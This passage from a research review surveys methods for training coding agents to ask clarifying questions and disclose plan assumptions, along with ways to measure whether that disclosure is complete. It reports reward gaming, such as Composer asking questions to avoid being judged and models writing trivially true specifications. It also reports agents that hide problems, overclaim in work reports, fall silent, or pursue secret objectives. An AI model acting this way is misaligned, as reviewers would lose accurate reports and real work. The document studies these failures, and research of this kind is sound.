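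However, the table is only weak evidence that unanswerable questions do harm, though they clearly fail to help. The full version of CLARITI asked about 1.9 unanswerable questions per issue, slightly more than the 1.6 from the version without that stage. And 24.4% is no worse than the result with no questions. The content of the questions may matter more than the number that go unanswered, and with 250 issues, some of the gap could be chance.

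CLARITI also reads only the issue. It did worse than GPT-5 when spotting a gap required a good understanding of the code. In the export example, the agent would need to read `export.py` to see that the reply contains a file that other programs might depend on.

### Simulated users who dislike some questions

Sun and colleagues trained a complete agent that can ask questions at any point while it works. They call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalisation, and the training environment UserVille.

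UserVille first makes each request vague by having a language model rewrite the issue with at most one key detail, which reduces the average length from 193.8 words to 11.4. A simulated user has the original issue and one of 20 preferences about questions. For example, one user answers only multiple-choice questions, another replies only at the start, and others want a single question at a time or none. The researchers used 12 preferences in training and kept eight for testing, including those of a user who speaks only Italian and one who expects a joke in every question.

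The simulated user also classifies how much effort each question takes:

- **Low:** the original issue contains the answer.
- **Medium:** the issue doesn't contain it, and the user eventually says "I don't know".
- **High:** the user would have to do some work to find out, such as reading the code.

The total reward for an attempt has three parts:

R = task score + effort score + preference score

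The effort score is +0.05 if every question is low-effort. Otherwise, it is −0.1 for each medium-effort question and −0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference score is +0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference, with penalties of different sizes for violations. The algorithm limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1 before computing the advantage.

### One conversation's reward

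In one of the researchers' examples, a user reports that removing a column from a table of measurements over time produces a confusing error. According to the message, the program expected "time" as the first column but found "time". The agent reads the code and tries removing various columns, but can't reproduce the error. It describes what it tried and asks which steps led to the message. The user replies that they had changed a setting to make a second column required, then removed that column. The agent now understands the bug and fixes it.

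The original issue contained the answer and the question suited the user's preference, so the training rule would give this attempt 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10. Small changes to the conversation would change the total:

| What happens | Total | After limiting |
|---|---|---|
| One easy question, correct fix | 1.10 | 1 |
| Also one question the user can't answer, correct fix | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Also one question that requires reading the code, correct fix | 0.55 | 0.55 |
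| One easy question, wrong fix | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Also one question the user can't answer, wrong fix | −0.05 | 0 |

Because the total can't exceed 1, an agent that solves the task completely gains nothing from the bonuses. Further bad questions also carry no penalty once the total has fallen to zero, as it has in the last attempt in the table. The upper limit probably has little effect in training, where the agent searches for functions and usually gets a partial score.

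In a preliminary test, the penalties mattered more than the bonuses. Without either, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, and 51% of them were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81 questions per task, and 90% were good. Adding the bonuses raised these figures to 1.10 questions and 93%.

### What PPP's agent learned

After training, the agent asked a question on every vague request in the function-finding task, up from about half, and still rarely asked when the request was precise. The number of medium-effort questions rose at first and then fell, so the agent seems to have started asking more questions before it learned to ask good ones. An agent trained without the effort score asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer.

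The training carried over to writing complete fixes. On 100 vaguely described issues, the agent's success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. When the same issues came with their full descriptions, the success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a drop that could be due to chance. The agent also adapted to the eight unfamiliar preferences. By contrast, an agent trained without the preference score gradually stopped following formatting requests it had followed almost perfectly before.

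The researchers then recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked through 100 issues with each of three anonymous agents. Participants gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79%. It resolved 71% of the issues, compared with 70% for the model before training and 85% for GPT-5.

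People also found its questions harder to answer than the simulated users had. They rated more of its questions as high-effort than the other two agents' questions, and some complained that it asked generic questions or repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The participants could see the full issue and a correct fix, so ordinary users would probably struggle more.

### Measuring what an answer contributed

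CLARITI's judge predicts whether a question will be useful. CIGAsk, the method presented in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measures whether the user's reply actually helped. Let y be the correct final answer. A copy of the model that stays fixed during training estimates the probability of y twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with that reply deleted:

gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it)

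Suppose the fixed model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.6 with it. The gain is log 3, or about 1.10, and the agent's reward for the question is 0.3 times this amount. A reply that only repeats the request leaves the probability about the same, so the reward is close to zero. This gain can be computed only after the reply, and only if somebody has supplied the correct answer, whereas value of information, discussed earlier, is estimated before asking.

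The gain can't teach an agent to start asking, because an attempt without questions contains no reply to score. The method therefore adds a bonus based on labels that mark each request as clear or ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The researchers tested the method on question answering, not coding. In their main dataset, a user might ask for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model prompted to ask questions said, "Could you provide more context?", which didn't help. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

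Imitation alone produced no questions and gave an F1 score of 0.581, while the full method reached 0.795. Removing the information gain reduced this to 0.744, and removing the bonus reduced it to 0.736. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% for the full method. It also wrote more faulty questions, such as ones it then answered itself.

The scoring model had to stay fixed, because the F1 score fell to 0.607 when the model in training scored its own questions. The quality of the simulated user also mattered. When a small model played the user, its replies were consistent with the user's real intent in only one of the eight cases the researchers checked, and training with it produced a score of 0.677.

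The trained model still asked a question on 26% of clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in the dataset are ambiguous, so if the test set has the same mix, about 60% of the requests that prompted a question were already clear. A version built on another model, Gemma, did so on only 3.1% of clear requests, so the high rate isn't inherent in the method.

Applying this to code would be harder because a bug may have many good fixes, whereas a question about a company's accounts has one short answer. A reply that leads towards a different valid fix could make the reference fix less probable and so earn a negative reward.

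### When to stop asking

Some training methods reward good questions without limiting how many the model asks. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to handle bookings for hotels, restaurants and trains. At each step, the model earned up to one point for writing its reasoning and a question in the required format, plus a score from a model judge for the question's quality. The reward did not depend on whether the booking succeeded.

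Even so, successful bookings rose from 25.63% to 46.17%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.12 turns to 5.82. Training on pairs of good and bad conversations did about as well, at 45.73%. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not discourage unnecessary questions, and that this could lead a model to ask too many in other settings. The format score makes the problem worse, because a model that correctly decides not to ask gets only partial credit.

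The obvious remedy is to penalize each question. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this in simulated shopping conversations where a customer refers to an item without making clear which one. The agent can ask up to three questions about features such as brand or price, and it loses 0.1 points for each. It gains 1 point for naming the right item and loses 1 for naming the wrong one.

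Suppose the agent earns 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. If its best guess is right with probability p, guessing now has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. Asking one question that settles the matter yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.95. If settling it takes two questions, the threshold falls to 0.90. The threshold also depends on the penalty per question. With a penalty of 0.5 and one question needed, the agent would guess when it was only 75% sure.

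The researchers could calculate the best number of questions for every conversation, so they could check whether each method stopped at the right time.

| Method | Average reward | Stopped correctly when two questions were needed | When three or more were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% |
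| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The untrained model would have scored higher, at 0.584, if it had never asked a question. Imitation worked far better here than in ClarifyCoder because of the program that supplied the examples. It had access to the right item and always picked the question that best divided the remaining candidates, but nobody has such a program for coding requests.

Training the imitation model further with either GRPO or ArCHer made it worse at asking several questions in a row. GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, whether the question was useful or pointless. But ArCHer estimates the value of each turn separately and did no better, so shared credit can't be the whole explanation.

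BACE, the researchers' method, leaves the imitation model unchanged. At each turn, that model writes one question and one answer, and a small trained component chooses between them using a record of which items are still possible. In over 99% of cases, the component chose the question if more than one item remained and the answer otherwise. This rule works because the agent receives a list of candidates at the start. Only 48 test conversations needed three or more questions, so the results in the last column of the table are uncertain.

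A coding agent has no ready-made list of what the user might mean, but it could list its plan's assumptions, track which ones are unresolved, and decide separately whether any are worth asking the user about.

### How agents game rewards for questions

The clearest case of an agent gaming such a reward is in Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, which describes how the company trains its commercial coding agent partly on users' responses to it. Some of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate dropped sharply until Cursor noticed and corrected the reward.

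Asking questions had become a way for the agent to avoid being judged. From the outside, it would have looked more careful, because it would have scored better on a count of questions and each question may have been reasonable.

The methods in this section are open to different kinds of gaming, depending on where the reward comes from.

| Method | What supplies the reward | Main cost | How a model could game it |
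|---|---|---|---|
| CLARITI | A judge with the complete issue | Up to six judge calls for each set of questions | Ask one safe question about the error |
| PPP | The task result and a simulated user | A full agent run for each attempt | Ask easy questions that don't help |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer and labels for ambiguity | Labelled data; 22 hours on eight large GPUs | Get the user to reveal the answer |
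| SpeakRL | A judge that rates each question | A judge call for each question | Ask more than necessary |
| BACE | The correct answer and a price per question | 18 to 19 GPU hours; a list of candidates | Exploit a badly chosen price |

Designers can block some of these routes. The simulated user in CIGAsk may not state any figures and has to push back on vague requests for more detail. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine several reward signals for a model that asks questions when one agent hands work to another. The model gains a point if its question settles the matter, loses one if it needs to ask again, and incurs a further penalty for repeated questions. It also receives a final score for the task. Without this score, the model could earn the point by dropping the subject.

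Including the task result is the best general protection, since a model can't improve that result just by impressing a judge. But it is also the most resource-intensive signal, and it misses mistakes that the tests don't cover.

### From questions to stated assumptions

Several parts of these rewards would also work for scoring a list of assumptions. CLARITI's first stage would remove statements that repeat the ticket, and its second would remove stock phrases such as "assumes the database is available". Its weights could shift from error messages to assumptions that would undermine the plan if they were false. A small penalty per item, like the one in the shopping study, would discourage long lists.

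Answerability transfers worst. CLARITI and PPP both treat the written issue as everything the user knows. Suppose an agent working on the export ticket asks, "Does any program read the file from the reply?" The complete ticket doesn't mention the partner's script, so CLARITI's judge would call the question unanswerable, and PPP's simulated user would say "I don't know" and deduct 0.1. This training would steer an agent away from questions about tacit constraints. To avoid this, researchers would have to give the simulated user some facts missing from the issue, and perhaps simulate a colleague who knows what the user doesn't.

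The value of a stated assumption is also harder to score than that of a question. A question normally gets a reply, so a method like CIGAsk can compare the outcome with and without it. Reviewers often don't reply to a stated assumption, and as with Waypoint, their silence doesn't show that they agreed.

Rewarding the agent only when a reviewer corrects an assumption would be worse. True assumptions would earn nothing, and the agent could earn reward by making obvious mistakes for the reviewer to find. Rewarding stated assumptions, unlike rewarding questions, also requires checking whether the plan depends on the assumptions the agent lists.

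## Training agents to state their assumptions

No published work appears to train coding agents directly to state the assumptions behind their plans. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, divides the field into generating, understanding, maintaining, securing and testing code, none of which covers telling a reviewer what a plan assumes. *HiddenLens* (2026) is closer, but it fine-tunes a model only to sort the hidden assumptions in written requirements into six categories. The nearest evidence comes from training models to admit errors, to mention what influenced an answer, or to predict what an action will do. A method for applying any of this to plans still has to be designed, and the design below is untested.

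### Why agents keep quiet about what they notice

Agents often don't tell the user about problems they have noticed. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents tasks with a gap, such as no indication of which column to predict. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the gap in its reasoning or code 64% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Nano never did. But no model told the user more than 4% of the time that its choice could be overridden. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) gave three open models a saved user preference and a standard procedure that contradicted each other, for example by naming different servers to deploy to. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent didn't mention the contradiction.

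More reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents that could write private notes before replying. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the system could only cancel the whole order. Without private notes, the agent explained this and the customer kept the order. When it had to write notes first, it didn't mention the restriction in its reply, and the customer agreed to the cancellation.

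Current training may even discourage disclosure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that graders may rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims to be complete. Confident closing language can also sway model judges, according to research cited in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). A judge comparing two versions of the export plan could easily prefer the one that doesn't disclose the guess about callers.

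*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure, because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking. This makes sense when testing whether agents ask questions, but using the same rule as a training signal would penalize an agent for stating its assumption openly.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) proposes rewards that encourage models to reveal what they know. Applying such a reward to plans requires labels that record which assumptions each plan depends on and, ideally, whether those assumptions are true.

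### Where labels could come from

Researchers could plant a constraint in a task and withhold it from the agent. For the export ticket, they would build a small copy of the company's system, including a nightly script that reads the file from the reply, and show the agent only the repository. A plan that replaces the file with a job number would break the script, so the researchers know it contains a mismatch. They can generate many such tasks and confirm whether each plan contained a mismatch by running the script against the finished code. They should also write the constraint into the ticket and have the agent plan several more times. If the new plans break the script too, the agent is ignoring the constraint, and stating assumptions wouldn't fix that.

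The main weakness of planting is that it covers only the assumptions researchers think of. An agent trained on partner scripts and migration rules may learn to mention those two concerns in every plan. It may also state a real assumption that nobody planted, which would be wrongly labeled irrelevant.

Corrections from real reviewers don't rely on invented constraints, but they are scarce. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched 32 transcripts of coding sessions, each about a million tokens (short pieces of text) long, and found 142 cases where a user's correction could be matched to something the agent had done. At that rate, collecting 3,000 examples, the number CLARITI learned from by imitation, would take almost 700 such transcripts. The real number would be higher, since many corrections concern matters such as style or leftover temporary files. Plans that users didn't correct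 may still be flawed, and some corrections are mistaken.

Labels can also come from differences between plans for the same request. Developers described in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) already compare plans by hand. They had several agents write plans and used the disagreements to expose weak assumptions. If six of ten plans have an export feature return a job number and four have it return the file, software can label the form of the reply as a choice that every plan should mention.

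These labels are easy to produce, but they don't show which choice is right, and some differences between plans are trivial or errors. They also miss the choices an agent makes consistently. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, agents made the same default choice almost every time, so comparing their plans would have produced no label. An agent trained only on such differences would learn to disclose the choices it makes inconsistently. An agent trained on lists written by another model, like most of the reference for Wu's AssumptionMiner, would learn to overlook the assumptions that model overlooks.

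A sensible approach would be to train the agent on planted constraints, where the answer is known, and test it on real corrections to see whether it has learned anything beyond the researchers' own ideas.

### A worked reward

Suppose a task contains one planted mismatch. The agent earns 1 point for stating it and loses a fixed amount for each irrelevant statement. The table shows the score for three possible lists of statements.

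| The agent's list | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mismatch and 2 irrelevant statements | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| The mismatch and 19 irrelevant statements | 1 | −0.9 | −10.4 |

Without a penalty on the number of assumptions stated, a list of three scores the same as a list of twenty. The agent learns to pad its list, because any extra statement might name the planted mismatch. With a penalty of 0.6, even a short list that includes the mismatch scores lower than stating no assumptions. A penalty of 0.1 favours the short list.

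More generally, let q be the probability that a statement names the mismatch and c the penalty if it doesn't. Adding the statement changes the expected score by q − (1 − q)c, so it is worth adding when

q > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is about 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 37.5% for a penalty of 0.6. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the mismatch concerns callers that can't collect their files later, it should say so only under the smaller penalty.

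Limiting the total penalty would stop a long list from scoring worse than silence. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such a limit to train models for open-ended writing and drawing. The model earns one point for each preference it helps a simulated user discover, and loses at most one point per reply for length. But once a list reaches the limit, adding more irrelevant statements doesn't lower its score. If the penalties in the example could total at most 1, a list that states the mismatch would score 0 whether it had ten irrelevant statements or a hundred.

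Their simulated user would be useful for tacit constraints because it can't mention a preference until the model's reply raises it, by asking about it or showing an example. Researchers could simulate a colleague who knows about the partner's script but thinks of it only when the plan mentions what callers will receive. The agent would then be rewarded for writing something that reminds the colleague of the script.

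Training on the example reward could also favour risky plans with good disclosures over safe plans. A plan that keeps the old reply for existing callers has no mismatch to state, so it can score at most 0, while a plan that breaks the script and states the risk can score 1. The reward should therefore also give 1 to any plan that satisfies the planted constraint.

### Boilerplate

A length penalty can't stop an agent from writing one sentence vague enough to cover everything, such as "This assumes that no other systems are affected." A lenient judge might decide that this includes the partner's script and award the full point.

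Similar behaviour has already appeared in models trained to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program requires and guarantees. The model in *Re:Form* (2025) earned a reward when an automatic verifier accepted its specification, and it learned to write weak ones that were trivially true. *Re:Form* therefore added a reward for specifications at least as precise as a reference. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to specifications such as `ensures true`, which guarantees nothing. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

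Judging whether an English sentence is empty is harder, but researchers could check it against two plans, one that replaces the file with a job number and one that keeps the old reply. "No other systems are affected" fits both plans, but only the first plan needs "Every caller can collect the file later" to be true. The agent should earn the point only if its statement distinguishes the plans.

### Learned silence

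Even a well-chosen penalty can train an agent to say nothing. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that earn 1 for a right answer, lose λ for a wrong one and get 0 for declining to answer. A rational model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as in the disclosure example. But during training, a model can drift towards declining everything.

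Let p be the probability that the model answers. Each training step changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as answers become rare. Training usually also includes a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but the effect of this term shrinks by the same factor. If answering every question loses points on average, and the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, then losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the reward nor the additional term does much to make it start again.

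The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps of an experiment, the rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again, but this was a single run. The mathematical proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, so the experiments are the better evidence that this happens in practice.

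GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, can make this worse. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one agent states an assumption and the other seven say nothing. If the statement is right, it scores 1 and its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong, it scores −0.1 and its advantage is −2.65. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it punishes a wrong statement as strongly as it rewards a right one. An assumption is then worth stating only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, up from 9%, so the agent learns to omit the 20% risk that the reward was meant to bring out.

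Disclosure training could meet the conditions for this collapse if few training plans contain a planted mismatch. With a penalty of 0.1, an agent that makes one statement per plan loses points on average if fewer than about 9% of its statements name a mismatch.

Che and colleagues address this by having the model answer every question and report its confidence. The confidence is scored as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and c is the reported confidence. The model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right, and developers decide afterwards which answers to show. In their experiments, this increased accuracy and the number of questions answered, and improved the confidence estimates.

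The agent could report the probability that each assumption in its plan is false. If it reports 20%, it scores 0.36 when the assumption is false and 0.96 when it is true. The reviewer would see only the assumptions whose reported probability of being false is above a chosen threshold. But the agent could avoid a bad score by leaving an assumption off the list, so a checklist or a separate model would have to supply the assumptions.

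### Admitting errors when asked

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes using only 770 short conversations. They wrote 385 factual questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each conversation, a user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

The original and trained models were also tested on much longer tasks, with instructions that gave them a second objective and told them to keep it secret. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having such an objective, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. However, it still pursued the secret objective as often as it had before training.

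The model generalised surprisingly far from so few examples, but its instructions stated the secret objective, so it only had to reveal information it already had. An agent that has never considered the partner's script has no such information to reveal.

The admission also comes after the action. A plan-stage version would ask the agent which of its claims it had not checked, after it wrote the plan but before it edited anything. The log of files and commands could supply many of the labels. If the plan says that the database query is slow and the agent never timed it, the honest answer is that it hasn't checked that claim.

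OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions rewards an honesty report separately from the task, so admitting a guess can't lower the task score. For a plan, one judge could grade the proposed changes without seeing the list of assumptions, and the list could be scored against planted constraints. A judge's preference for confident plans would then have no effect on disclosure.

### Mentioning what influenced a choice

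In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to mention hints that had influenced it. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".

1. Ask each question with and without the hint. If the model switches to the suggested answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is misleading.
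2. Have another model edit the reasoning so that it acknowledges the hint, and fine-tune on the result.
3. Train the model with a faulty reward that pays for following hints, including kinds it didn't see in step 2.

On those new kinds of hint, the share of influenced answers that mentioned the hint rose from 8% to 43% after fine-tuning, and to 94% after training with the faulty reward. Without the fine-tuning, it reached only about 11%. By the end, every version of the model followed almost all the hints. With the fine-tuning, 6% of responses followed a hint without mentioning it, compared with 88% without the fine-tuning.

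Training never directly rewarded the model for mentioning hints, yet it kept mentioning them, and more often over time, though the quality of the mentions declined. Early on, many named both the suggested answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. Later they became stock phrases about having a hint, which the model used almost every time. By then nearly every answer did depend on a hint, so these mentions were almost always true. In plans, most possible influences don't matter, so the same habit would produce boilerplate.

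This method works inside the model's reasoning, before the final answer. To use it for plans, researchers would need to know what influenced a choice. The trials by Zhu and colleagues suggest they could find out by moving example files, which changed the agents' choices. If an agent returns IDs as text only when a neighbouring file does, researchers could edit its plan to say that it copied the format from that file, then train on the edited plan. They should also include plans where moving the file makes no difference, to discourage stock phrases. The method can't cover the partner's script, because a fact the agent has never seen can't influence it.

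### Stating beliefs that a test can check

The closest work on coding agents is *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and predicts whether its next check will pass and whether the command will run cleanly. It also marks the prediction as "trust" or "abstain". Running the command then shows whether the prediction was right.

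The agent first learns from successful runs in which the researchers have filled in the predictions from the actual results. It then trains by reinforcement learning. A correct trusted prediction earns α, a wrong one loses γ, and abstaining costs a fixed amount. They set

γ = α × q\* / (1 − q\*)

where q\* is the accuracy they want from trusted predictions. If q\* is 80%, a wrong prediction costs four times what a correct one earns. The agent has to write a prediction even when it abstains, and abstaining isn't free, so this design gives it less room to fall silent than the rule that Che and colleagues studied. The share of predictions it trusted in fact doubled during training.

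The 32-billion-parameter agent solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for an agent trained the same way without stated beliefs. When the researchers kept the predictions but removed the rewards for individual steps, the agent solved 54.2%, so about half the gain remained. The accuracy of its predictions about checks rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning.

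The one-sentence summary received no direct training signal because, in the paper's words, "nothing checks a summary". An ordinary list of assumptions would have the same problem. ANTE's predictions, like a plan's assumptions, come before the action, but they concern the next command, whose result arrives almost immediately.

The agent could predict in its plan that the database query takes most of the export's time, and a timing test would show whether this is true. But no command in the repository can test whether every caller will accept a delayed file. For that assumption, the planted script would have to serve as the test, at least during training.

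### Instructions instead of training

A team could add the rule "List the assumptions your plan depends on" to the project's instructions. This takes a minute and works with any agent, so training is only worthwhile if it does noticeably better. No study seems to have compared the two as ways of getting agents to state assumptions in their plans, but several have measured how well instructions work for related behaviour.

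Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 29 preferences taken from real corrections, such as cleaning up temporary files.

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved from a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks while it worked | 70.1% |

Written rules helped a great deal, but agents still broke almost half of them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. Adding checks improved results much further without any training. A check can easily confirm that a plan lists assumptions, but it can't detect whether the list omits the one that matters.

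Software can also force an agent to disclose what it is doing. In *EPISTEME* (2026), the program that runs the agent's commands blocks each one until the agent declares what kind of action it is. A reviewer can then look for contradictions, such as a command declared as read-only that edits a file. On tasks that agents could pass only by cheating, these declarations exposed the cheating. A similar rule could block the first edit to `export.py` until the plan listed an assumption for it. The agent would have to write an assumption, but the command's effects would not show whether it was the right one.

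Kim and colleagues directly compared prompting with training, but on writing and drawing tasks rather than coding. Prompting the models to help users discover their preferences raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score in creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score in drawing from 45.6% to 40.0%. Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options. Training improved discovery by around 10% over the best alternative. Much of the testing used the same kind of simulated user as the training, but 75 people who tried the models on writing tasks were also more satisfied with the trained ones.

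*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a plan to measure how fully agents disclose the outside libraries they add to their code. The researchers will count the libraries an agent adds and the share it names in its reply, with and without an instruction to list them all. An agent that adds four libraries and names three would score 0.75. The researchers expect agents to omit some libraries even with the instruction. Disclosure is easy to check for libraries, because software can find every one in the code.

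A company that wants better plans today should therefore start by instructing its agent to list its assumptions and checking that the list exists. Training is more promising for teaching an agent which assumptions to list, since a general instruction helps little with that choice. To show that training is worth the cost, researchers would have to compare a trained agent with an untrained copy given a good instruction, on constraints that neither has seen.

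## Measuring whether disclosure is complete and truthful

A single score for an agent's list of assumptions can hide very different failures, so each failure needs its own measurement. The agent may omit the assumption that breaks a customer's script, or list it among thirty others, where it is easy to miss. It may give reasons that didn't influence its choices. Or it may state everything properly to a reviewer who doesn't notice the problem.

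### Four questions about one plan

An evaluation should ask four questions separately:

- **Completeness:** does the plan state the assumptions that matter?
- **Relevance:** does it leave out the ones that don't?
- **Faithfulness:** did the stated assumptions determine the plan?
- **Detection:** does a reviewer catch the mismatch?

The export plan makes three assumptions that matter: every caller can collect the file later, the database query causes the timeout, and the migration may run in working hours. Here are four ways to disclose them.

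| What the plan states | Complete | Relevant | Faithful | Reviewer catches the script problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assumption about callers, read by the colleague who knows the script | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three, among thirty trivial ones | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| All three, but the agent would have chosen a background job whatever caused the timeout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the colleague reads it |
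| All three, read only by the ticket's author | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The third row distinguishes an assumption the plan *depends* on, without which it would fail, from one that *determined* the plan, without which the agent would have planned something else. If the plan depends on the stated cause of the timeout but that assumption didn't determine it, a reviewer can correct the cause and get the same design back.

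Existing scores combine these questions or measure something else. AssumptionMiner's strict F1 of 0.66 combines completeness with relevance, while SWE-Clar's understanding score measures what an agent has learned from a client, whether or not it tells anyone. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing clarifying questions before coding, and its results show what a combined score can hide. When GPT-5.5 was simply told to ask questions, 59% of its questions concerned key points, but it asked about only 15% of the key points. GPT-5-mini, using ClarifyGPT, asked about 37% of them, but only 14% of its questions were useful. Those figures give similar F1 scores, roughly 0.24 and 0.20, although the first agent asks too little and the second asks far too much.

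### Planted constraints

Planted constraints could supply labels for training, and they can also be used to measure how complete a disclosure is. In the export ticket example, researchers would check whether the plan states the assumption that the hidden script contradicts.

A model should not be able to satisfy the planted constraint by luck. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) includes a task only if reference models that can't ask for help pass it at most 5% of the time. Its tasks contain "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. For example, one database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

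To make guessing even harder at one level of ICAE-Bench, Peng and colleagues instructed a model to hide only the least guessable details, such as deliberate typos and obscure constants, and to write an exact answer for each. This makes scoring easy, but the hidden details are a poor imitation of tacit constraints. An agent can see that a constant is missing from the specification, but it has no such sign that the migration policy is missing, because running a migration straight away looks like the normal thing to do.

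Researchers also need to know what they can fairly expect of the agent. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, sorts requirements into those the prompt states, those an agent can infer, and those that are truly ambiguous. It uses repeated attempts at a task to distinguish the last two. If several agents keep the file in the reply without knowing about the script, the repository probably contained a clue that they should, and an agent that broke the script should have looked more carefully. If none do, stating the assumption is about the most researchers can expect of an agent.

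Testing whether the listed assumptions are relevant requires a control that changes what the agent can see. Researchers could add a document to the repository showing that only the website requests exports. An agent that still lists "every caller can collect the file later" as an unchecked guess is probably reciting boilerplate. Removing the hidden script would not work as a control, because the agent never sees the script and would write the same list without it.

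### Counting what an agent disclosed

Completeness is much easier to measure when software can count everything the agent should have disclosed. For outside libraries, the June 2026 protocol *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* defines two scores:

Coverage = |disclosed ∩ used| / |used|

Precision = |correctly disclosed| / |disclosed|

A library counts as used if the new code refers to it after importing it. Software finds these libraries by reading the import statements and installation commands. A disclosed library counts as correct if the code uses it and it exists in the public registry. The registry check catches invented names.

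Suppose the export agent's code uses Celery for background jobs, Boto3 for storage and OpenPyXL for spreadsheets, and its reply names Celery, Boto3 and Redis. Coverage and precision are both two thirds. An agent could raise coverage to 1 by naming every library it knows, but its precision would fall sharply.

The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex on five projects in Python and JavaScript. The protocol has no results, and no later study appears to have measured the same thing. *YUL* (2026) also studies the libraries that agents choose, but it measures whether their versions are out of date. One of the protocol's hypotheses, that agents will disclose wrong libraries, is too easy to confirm because a single wrong name in a single session would count as support.

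The closest later data cover what agents report after they finish. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed the 5,851 sessions in the SWE-chat collection. The agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven, and a model that read only this message could reconstruct about a fifth of the action log. Users don't need a list of every file the agent opened, so these low figures don't necessarily mean the reports are inadequate.

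Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared how closely an agent's final report matches its plan and its log. They reduced all three to sequences of action types, such as reading and editing, and measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in order, in each of the other two. Reports did not generally match the plan better than the log, but they leaned towards the plan as the work diverged from it. A reviewer who approved a plan and then reads only the final message may therefore be falsely reassured when the agent has changed course.

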